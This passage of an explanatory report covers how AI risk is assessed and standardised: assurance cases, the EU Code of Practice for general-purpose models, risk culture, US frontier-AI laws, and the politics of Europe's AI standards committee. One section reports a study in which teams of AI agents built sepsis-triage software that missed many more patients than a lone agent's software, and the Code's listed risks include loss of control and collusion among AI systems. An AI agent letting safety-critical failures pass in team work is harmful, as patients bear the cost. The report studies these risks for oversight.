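A board would also fit awkwardly into the European system. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so every change to the method would need another review before it could support a presumption of conformity. Manheim and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Those analogies are good evidence that such boards can last, but they don't show that fixed AI standards do more harm than having none. Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies can capture the bodies that set standards,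 and a small board with great influence would be an attractive target.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as safety, in a particular setting. It starts with a claim, breaks that claim into supporting claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used such cases for railways, aircraft and oil platforms. For the hiring tool, the main claim might be that recruiters will catch enough of its mistakes to keep lost interviews below the provider's limit.

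| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software shows recruiters some low-ranked applications. | A software test | An employer switches the feature off. |
| Recruiters recognise the good ones. | The trial with planted applications | The planted ones were easier than real ones. |
| Recruiters still pay attention a year later. | Logs from employers | Employers don't send their logs. |

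Setting out the argument makes missing evidence easy to see. A provider could pass the planted test and keep perfect records but still have nothing to put in the third row. An auditor working through a list of separate requirements might tick off the first two without noticing the missing evidence. An assurance case can also connect a product's properties with people's conduct, which the Commission's checklist tends to separate.

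People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had missed the key dangers because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

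A standard can require a provider to write an assurance case, attach evidence to every claim and record the strongest objections, and an auditor can check that the provider has done so. But auditors must use their judgement to decide whether the argument is convincing, and two competent auditors may disagree, so it would be hard to satisfy the criterion on arbitrary choices with an assurance case alone. An assurance case would work better as a supplement to a performance test than as a substitute for one. Requiring one would also not have fixed the problem of New York's missing reports, because an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply to it won't write an assurance case either.

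### From the name of a risk to a grade

Auditors could agree more often if they shared definitions and scoring methods. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes a scheme that Eticas developed from audits of more than fifty systems. The scheme sorts AI risks into 10 categories and 70 narrower types, each meant to be testable with a single method, and maps them to 18 frameworks, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

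In their worked example, GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, leaks personal data. The figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, rather than from a client's system. The test puts email addresses into the model's input and counts how often the model reveals them.

| Condition | Addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples of leaking in the input | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
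| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

The method bases the grade on the highest severity, 5, which gives the worst grade, E. It also labels the problem "systemic", because two of the three results were at severity 3 or above. Averaging the three rates would have given 45% and hidden both the model's good behaviour under no pressure and how badly it did after a single example. The thresholds depend on the kind of leak. Severity 5 starts at 60% when the address comes from the user's own input, but at 30% when the model has memorised it from its training data, because people don't know that they are exposed.

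With rules this explicit, a second auditor with the same results would have to give the same grade. A public scheme of this kind might have narrowed the gap between one violation and 17 in the audits of the 32 New York companies. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish thresholds only for the worked example and call them a first attempt. The company keeps the others private as part of its business. A buyer who gets a C for discrimination can't tell how close it was to a D, and a rival auditor can't reproduce the grade.

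The taxonomy is also least developed in the areas most relevant to the hiring example. Excessive reliance on AI, automation bias and the loss of meaningful human control belong to a category that Eticas still classes as "emerging" and hasn't published. The same is true of the category for an organisation's skills, capacity and leadership. An auditor checking whether recruiters oversee the tool effectively would find no public test there, and would have to start with something like the 100 planted applications.

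## General-purpose models, whose uses are not known in advance

The provider of the hiring tool may not have trained its own model. Many companies build products on a general-purpose AI model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write letters and repair software as well as rank job applications. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, collected with others in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), such a model is not an AI system on its own but becomes part of one when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

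prEN 18228 starts from a system's intended purpose, which is a poor starting point for the model alone. The model's developer doesn't know that one customer will use it to rank applicants, or how many applications that customer's recruiters will read. It therefore can't estimate how often a wrong ranking will cost someone an interview. A narrow statement of purpose would be untrue of a product sold for almost everything. A broad one, such as "helping people with text", would cover both a eulogy and a forged invoice, so it wouldn't help the developer find hazards.

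### Testing the model or its surroundings

A developer that can't list a model's uses can still test its *capabilities* (what it can do) and its *propensities* (what it tends to do). If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, every product built on it may have that ability too. The developer is also best placed to remove dangerous material from the training data before release. Once it has published a model for download, it can't take the copies back. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists research on dangerous capabilities and propensities among the priorities for AI safety.

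Testing the model can also reveal harm that no single customer would notice. Suppose 100 hiring tools use the same model, and it undervalues applicants with career breaks. The model's developer could find the pattern with one test.

Critics reply that a capability does no harm until someone has access to it and the safeguards fail. The same model is less dangerous behind identity checks, filters and staff who watch for misuse than as a free download whose safeguards anyone can remove. Song and colleagues concede part of this, writing that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world and that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. One article of the AI Act, read literally, would classify any of the most advanced models as a systemic risk, even one with near-perfect safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model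 must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk.

The two positions are compatible if capability tests estimate how much harm a model could do, and the setting in which it is used determines how likely that harm is. But the estimate can be too low if the testers don't try hard enough.

### How the Code of Practice works

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines both approaches. Its Safety and Security chapter lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 other factors, such as the number of users, the level of human oversight, and how the developer releases the model. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but developers who sign it agree to consider the software that others may build the model into. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code covers several risks specific to agents (AI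 systems that carry out tasks on their own), including collusion with other AI systems.

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose *systemic risk*. The AI Act uses this term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that signs the Code goes through four steps, at least before each release:

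1. Identify the risks. Every developer must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.
2. Analyse them. The developer gathers outside information such as incident records, tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate can be a word, such as "moderate". Monitoring continues after release, usually with free access for independent evaluators, who can also test a version with the fewest safeguards.
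3. Set acceptance criteria. For each of the four main risks, the developer defines measurable *tiers*, based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must justify them and add a safety margin.
4. Decide. The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

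Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 exercises in breaking into computers, and the developer's next tier for cyberattacks starts at ten successes. The model completes eight, but the previous model could complete three more within months of its release, once customers had given it better tools. With a safety margin of three, the developer would treat the new model as having reached the tier and would need the stronger safeguards it had planned for that level.

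Another developer could start the same tier at 15, because the Code lets each company choose the numbers, much as prEN 18228 lets the provider set the limit on lost interviews. Unlike prEN 18228, the Code requires the developer to report its reasoning to an outsider, the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time of release and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge its behaviour directly. However, the AI Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, and the Code lets the developer release the model without the Office's approval. Officials may therefore discover a badly chosen tier only after customers have the model.

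The Code is weaker on the flaw shared by the 100 hiring tools. It lists discrimination among the examples developers must consider, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older models can also undervalue career breaks, so a developer could conclude that the chapter does not cover the flaw. Responsibility would then fall on the 100 providers, each of which sees only part of the problem.

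Under the Code's own objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore overstates the Code's legal effect when it says that complying with it gives a presumption of conformity, as complying with a harmonised standard does. The underlying duties are binding, however, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

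### A catalogue for standards writers

The first step works only if somebody thinks of the right risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue intended to help with this. Each entry describes either a source of risk or a measure for reducing risk, and the entries range from data collection and training through testing, deployment and cybersecurity to effects on society. Gipiškis and colleagues, working at the AI Standards Lab, put the catalogue in the public domain so that committees could paste its text straight into a standard.

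One entry covers decisions based on private information that a model has inferred. A language model may be able to work out someone's age, gender or country of birth from their writing. If the provider of the hiring tool deleted names and birth dates from applications, it might think it had removed this information, but the model could still infer it from the covering letter.

The entries explain what each measure is but not when to use it. This makes the text easy to reuse under different laws, but a committee still has to do the hard part of deciding which measures to require. Gipiškis and colleagues mark some measures as experimental because researchers don't yet know their drawbacks well. They also warn that the catalogue is incomplete and doesn't rank the risks.

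They think the most difficult step is judging whether a risk is acceptable, because this takes both technical and moral judgement. They argue that neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral judgement alone, and that someone should investigate what society finds acceptable. The Code requires less, since a developer must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but can answer that they don't.

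Text reused between standards can also change meaning when they define the same term differently. In prEN 18228, "state of the art" means accepted good practice, but in the Code it means the forefront of research and governance, beyond best practice. A requirement to use "state-of-the-art" tests would therefore be much more demanding for a model developer than for the provider of a hiring tool.

Later work has stayed outside the formal standards system. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of these models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or done. The AI Act allows the Commission to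 request harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, but *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try the Code first.

### Commitment 8: who answers for the risk

Most of the Code concerns models, but Commitment 8 concerns the developer's organisation. Its three measures cover responsibilities, resources and culture. The first defines four responsibilities. A company can allocate them to suit its structure, but it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it adopts all the arrangements in the middle column, as appropriate to its risks. The checks in the last column are suggestions and don't come from the Code.

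| Responsibility | Who holds it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Whether it has ever delayed a release |
| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Whether each risk has a named owner |
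| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Who sets this person's pay, and on what basis |
| Assurance that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | What happened after the last critical finding |

The head of research owns the risk because they can change the model or stop the work. They may gain from an early launch, so a second executive with no stake in the launch monitors the risk. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands. But both executives may report to a chief executive who wants to release the product, and Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having a risk department.

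The second measure requires boards to oversee the staff, money, information and computing power provided to the people with these responsibilities. Computing power matters because a safety team may need a lot of it for testing, while the product teams want the same machines. An auditor could compare how much computing power the safety team requested with how much it got.

This measure might be excluded under the Commission's checklist if it were converted into a harmonised standard, because Commitment 8 relies on Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention budgets or culture.

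The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, sets out how to interpret Commitment 8 based on its wording, context and purpose, and on the EU principles that duties should be proportionate and that rules should have practical effect. It also compares the commitment's measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It gives priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for the first, which most needs clarification according to its abstract. A checklist suits that measure because it is easy to check whether a company has a risk committee. The paper gives only priorities for culture, which is harder to check.

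### Evidence of a healthy risk culture

The third measure requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists seven example indicators, including leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and no retaliation against whistleblowers. Because these are only examples, a company could concentrate on the easy ones, such as sending every employee the whistleblower policy once a year.

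Anonymous surveys are another indicator, but they can mislead. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom assess risks, and 94% of all staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. If 30 of the remaining 60 employees are risk assessors, then most of the risk assessors, whose concerns matter most, are afraid to speak. The company should therefore report results separately for the teams that assess risk, while keeping the groups large enough that managers can't guess who gave which answer.

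The Code also treats it as a good sign when staff actively use internal reporting channels and someone acts on the reports. Measuring use is better than counting a lack of complaints as success, as New York's enforcement department did with hiring tools. But heavy use can mean either that staff trust the channel or that the company has a lot of problems, so whether someone acts on the reports is a more useful indicator.

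More convincing evidence would come from decisions that required the company to give something up. An assessor could pick ten past releases at random and find out what the risk staff recommended for each, what the executives decided, and what happened to anyone who objected. If the staff asked for a delay four times and never got one, the survey results would matter much less. If they never asked, the assessor would have to interview them in private to find out why. The assessor could also easily check whether bonuses depend on the launch date, which would give staff a reason to keep quiet.

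None of this would guarantee that two auditors reach the same score. A standard could still require the company to keep the records and give an assessor access to staff, and let the assessor judge the culture.

### The same model, alone and in a team

The way a company divides responsibility may soon matter for its AI agents as well as its employees. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone still does so in a team of copies of itself. The study used five models from Anthropic, which also supported the research.

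In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed. They developed it using 400 patient records, and the researchers tested it on 100 others, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within budget meant treating at most 14 patients.

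In the ordinary team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software, which means it missed about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, 5 for another and 1 for the last.

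Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. They also had another AI model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team (percentage points) | Difference left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
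|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. Most of this arrangement's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that it worked because agents checked the whole system and fixed what they found. The specification, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested anything, and seems only to have made them more cautious. Having agents review each other's work, or telling each programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, didn't reliably close the gap.

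The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable approach. However, the agents' testing and fixing explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result wasn't statistically significant. The task was also badly designed, because the test set contained only 45 genuine articles. Any full list of 50 therefore had at least 10% misinformation, twice the limit the agents had to meet.

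The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so there is good evidence that organisation caused the differences in safety. It is less certain that diffused responsibility explains them, because the agents' behaviour wasn't randomly assigned. A higher safety score isn't always better, since software that treated every patient would score 100% but cost $4,000 per patient. All the models also came from one company.

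Testing one agent can't replace testing the team of agents a customer will use. Developers have some reason to test teams, because the Code lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk. The safety lead's success is mildly encouraging for Commitment 8, which gives named people responsibility and resources. But AI agents don't have bonuses or careers to protect, so the experiment can't show that the same arrangement would work in a company.

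### What three American states ask developers to publish

Unlike the Code, the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027.

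| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Publication | A safety framework, and a report before each new model | Much the same as California | Much the same, plus a summary of the audit |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Recognised standards | The framework describes how the developer approaches incorporating them | Much of the text follows California's | The framework describes how the developer incorporates them |

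According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards and industry best practices, so it could arguably comply by explaining why it follows very few. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a stronger requirement, that California's frameworks "show alignment" with national and international standards. The weaker duty still has some value, because critics can challenge the specifics of a published explanation.

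New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill for requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. In 2026 the legislature replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can make rules under the law, which could eventually make the duties more specific. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to go further by starting formal standard-setting and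 requiring companies to follow the resulting standards.

Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that developers must comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, so an auditor can compare a company's conduct with its promises. One drawback is that a developer that promises little has fewer commitments to break.

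Crowell & Moring reports that auditors of frontier AI in Illinois must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Unlike financial auditing, the field has no long-established body of such rules, so unless someone writes them by January 2028, the first auditors will have to choose their own methods.

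## Who drafts the standards and how long it takes

Illinois has left just over a year for someone to write auditing rules for frontier AI. The committee that writes Europe's AI standards took more than three years to publish its first one for high-risk systems. People who follow the committee's work still disagree about whether industry controls it.

### From request to citation

CEN and CENELEC set up this committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The table shows how a harmonised standard moves through it. Most of the details come from the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

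| Step | Who can speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Groups representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, which the Commission consults | The Commission, then CEN and CENELEC, which can accept or refuse |
| Working group | Experts appointed by national standards bodies, the same four groups, and Commission officials as observers | The working group, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | National standards bodies, by vote |
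| Formal vote | National standards bodies | National standards bodies, by vote |
| Citation | Commission officials who review the text | The Commission |
| Objection after citation | The European Parliament or an EU member state | The Commission, which can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation |

Experts write the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers, but only the national bodies vote on it. Each body settles its position in its own national AI committee. The four interest groups have no vote, and neither do the Commission's seven registered observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts, or the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which has advised the committee since January 2026.

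Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard, as the last row of the table shows, although critics complain that they cannot veto one. The same Commission that cited the standard decides whether the objection is right.

A dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 instead delayed the start of work on EN 18286, the quality management standard, by more than a year, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. National bodies then rejected the first draft at the enquiry, which closed in January 2026. Too few of them voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The editor proposed an answer to each of the enquiry's 1,288 comments, and the committee set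 aside five days in March for experts who wanted an answer reconsidered. The revised text went to a formal vote that closed in June, and the Commission cited the standard in October.

### Missed deadlines and what speed costs

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so the committee began writing standards before the law's wording was final. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That year it replaced the request with one based on the final Act, but by October the committee had not finished any standards for it.

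CEN-CENELEC then set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and adopted two exceptional measures. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. In 2026 the EU also postponed the duties for systems such as hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

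Both measures save time by letting fewer people change the text. The working groups still see the small group's draft, but only "for information and final comments", when it is late to propose a different approach.

Skipping the formal vote also changes how a national body should vote at the enquiry, because its comments would not be considered until the next edition. A national body might support the risk management draft but want "should consult" changed to "shall consult" in the clause on acceptable risk. Normally it would vote yes and attach a comment. Without the formal vote, it can force the change only by voting against the whole draft and hoping that enough other countries do the same.

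The first draft of EN 18286 got a second round because it failed. If it had narrowly passed and CEN-CENELEC had then skipped the vote, all 1,288 comments could have waited until after publication. Some of them probably concerned only punctuation, and nobody has published a count of how many improved the standard, but a committee can't know which comments it needed if it postpones them all.

The postponement frees providers of hiring tools from the Act's duties for 16 more months, which leaves job applicants without its protection during that time. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspect that large technology companies slow the committee down on purpose because they would rather settle matters at ISO and IEC. But an honest disagreement about ISO/IEC 42001 could have taken just as long.

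### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others who appeared in colleagues' posts or conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

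The committee sent out its own questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC says that 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, and that there is no guarantee they were representative.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | The committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
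| People counted | 143 | 146 |
| Size of the whole committee | More than 200, according to the Commission | 195 eligible |
| Share from industry among those counted | 55% | Less than half |
| Possible share from industry in the whole committee | 39% to 68%, if it had 200 members | Up to 62% |

The last row accounts for the missing people. Industry's share would be 39% if none of the 57 experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory didn't find worked in industry, and 68% if all of them did. The questionnaire has the same weakness, because 49 people didn't answer it. Neither count therefore shows whether industry has a majority.

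The industry share also depends on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them as industry, but a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire. Without the 24 consultants, its figure for industry drops from 55% to 38%. Consultants may also win clients by mentioning the committee on LinkedIn, and civil servants won't, which is an obvious reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees none.

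The Commission has given both accounts. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority, and a year later it cited the questionnaire. Industry's share may well have been close to half throughout.

### Why a majority may have little influence

Mélanie Gornet interviewed members of JTC 21 for a doctoral thesis. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can pay for it. Academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money, and are often frustrated.

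Suppose a working group has 20 members. Eleven come from universities and civil society and can spare three hours a week, while nine work for companies that pay them to spend 15. The eleven are a majority but supply 33 of the group's 168 weekly hours, or about 20%. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

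A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point. It looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". They would be counted as seven industry members, though they spoke for one company. A company's influence is even harder to see when it works through consultants, who don't have to declare their clients.

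Some disputes are settled at ISO/IEC before the European committee meets. More than a third of the standards the committee was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Of seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. The four interest groups have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, and attending both European and international meetings would double the cost. An expert who worked at both levels said that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO/IEC clauses as recommendations rather than requirements. If the European committee starts from such a text, its members have to argue separately for each clause they want to make a requirement ("shall").

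Much of the evidence for large companies' influence comes from anonymous people whom a campaign group chose to interview, and other evidence contradicts it. The body representing small firms leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Consumer experts sit in every working group. The companies that wanted to reuse the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not succeed. The interviews are good evidence of how large companies can gain influence, but not of how often that influence changed a clause.

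EU funding narrows the gap in resources but doesn't close it. The European Commission gives the four groups a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover all standards, including those for toys and lifts as well as AI. Trade unions get the least, €366,000.

Gornet also links the vagueness of the drafts to the pressure on experts. The AI Act requires technical specialists to deal with ethics and fundamental rights on a deadline, and many find this confusing. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping the text general, so it repeats the ethics charters and laws it was supposed to make practical. Gornet finished the thesis in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, before any of these drafts went out to enquiry, so later versions may be more precise. Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses, where a committee can be specific. That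 would help with hiring tools, but each new committee would need its own experts, and groups that can't keep up with one committee would have to follow several.

### What outsiders may read

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. Their code of conduct also forbids members to reveal who said something or whom that person works for. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes this rule but leaves out its qualifications. The rule covers only information that isn't in the official minutes, and it doesn't apply if the person consents. One argument for the rule is that an expert may accept a compromise more readily if a rival can't quote it afterwards.

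Money is another reason for secrecy. Experts assign the rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. Most experts receive nothing from these sales, and they or their employers pay for their travel.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made this arrangement harder to defend. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though private bodies write it, partly because the Commission has to monitor the work closely and check the result. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to harmonised standards, and the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them because people should be able to read the law.

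The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law, but argues that this happens only when they are cited. On that reading, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, which the national bodies still sell, but nobody can use the ruling to get drafts, agendas or minutes. The public therefore gains a right to read the text when it is too late to change it. The enquiry partly makes up for this by letting anyone comment on the draft, but readers still can't find out which options the working group rejected or who opposed them.

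The court may still go further. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Anjinho was investigating a July 2025 complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and balance the membership, as it does for the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

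The Commission has changed how it describes its role. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In February 2026, when the Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the *James Elliott* judgment, the Commission said its quoted statement was incomplete and accepted a duty of detailed monitoring. It cited its officials' attendance at the committee's meetings, its 2025 review of all the drafts, and the reports it requires every six months, which must cover participation.

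The Commission also defended the role of industry, arguing that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose people it needs. That is a good reason to include company experts, but it doesn't justify concealing who they are. On disclosure, the Commission replied that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that it holds no record of affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

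On 25 November 2026, Anjinho decided that there had been no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

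The Commission can fairly cite the Ombudsman's decision as approval of its own conduct. But the inquiry didn't cover CEN or CENELEC, which are private organizations, so the decision doesn't establish that the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman's suggestions also aren't binding.

### Would the October 2026 proposals help?

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the law would set clearer deadlines, strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, add transparency requirements, and make standards developed under EU law free to read. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

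EN 18286, a standard written to support the EU AI Act, was published three years and two months after the first request, only three days before the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start. A four-year process would have missed that date, which legislators had set before the standards were written. They could instead start the duties a fixed time after the standards are cited in the Official Journal, but then anyone able to slow the committee could postpone them.

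The proposal would also let providers use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is still in development, which could give them something to follow much sooner. For AI, the obvious candidate would have been the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which the national bodies then voted down. Unless the final law requires some form of approval first, a text that most of Europe's standards bodies don't support could gain legal weight as an interim document.

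If a committee fails altogether, the Commission could fall back on *common specifications*, technical rules that it adopts itself. A public authority would then make the difficult choices about rights, as many critics want. The Commission has AI experts, but it says turning legal requirements into technical specifications also takes industry expertise, so it would probably still need help from companies. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency, warns of unresolved copyright questions and of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before the wider reform. The Commission said in its February reply that it had no plans to adopt any for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the standards proved deficient.

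The proposal's participation rules rightly cover the national organisations that hold the votes as well as the European ones. A duty to ensure "effective participation" won't give a university researcher another 12 hours a week, but funding would. Requiring every expert to declare their employer and clients would cost almost nothing and would expose the seven colleagues with one manager. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small companies.

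Free access is the most convincing part of the proposal, which would turn the court's rulings into a general rule and create repositories where anyone could read the standards. A rejected applicant's lawyer could then check what a provider had promised to do. But national bodies would earn less from selling standards. If they raised membership fees to make up the loss, large companies would hardly notice, but some of the groups the reform is meant to help might have to leave.

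The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal. The risk management and logging standards are due in spring 2027, so the reform will probably come too late for their first editions. It could affect the second editions, in which the committee would have to deal with any comments it had put off.
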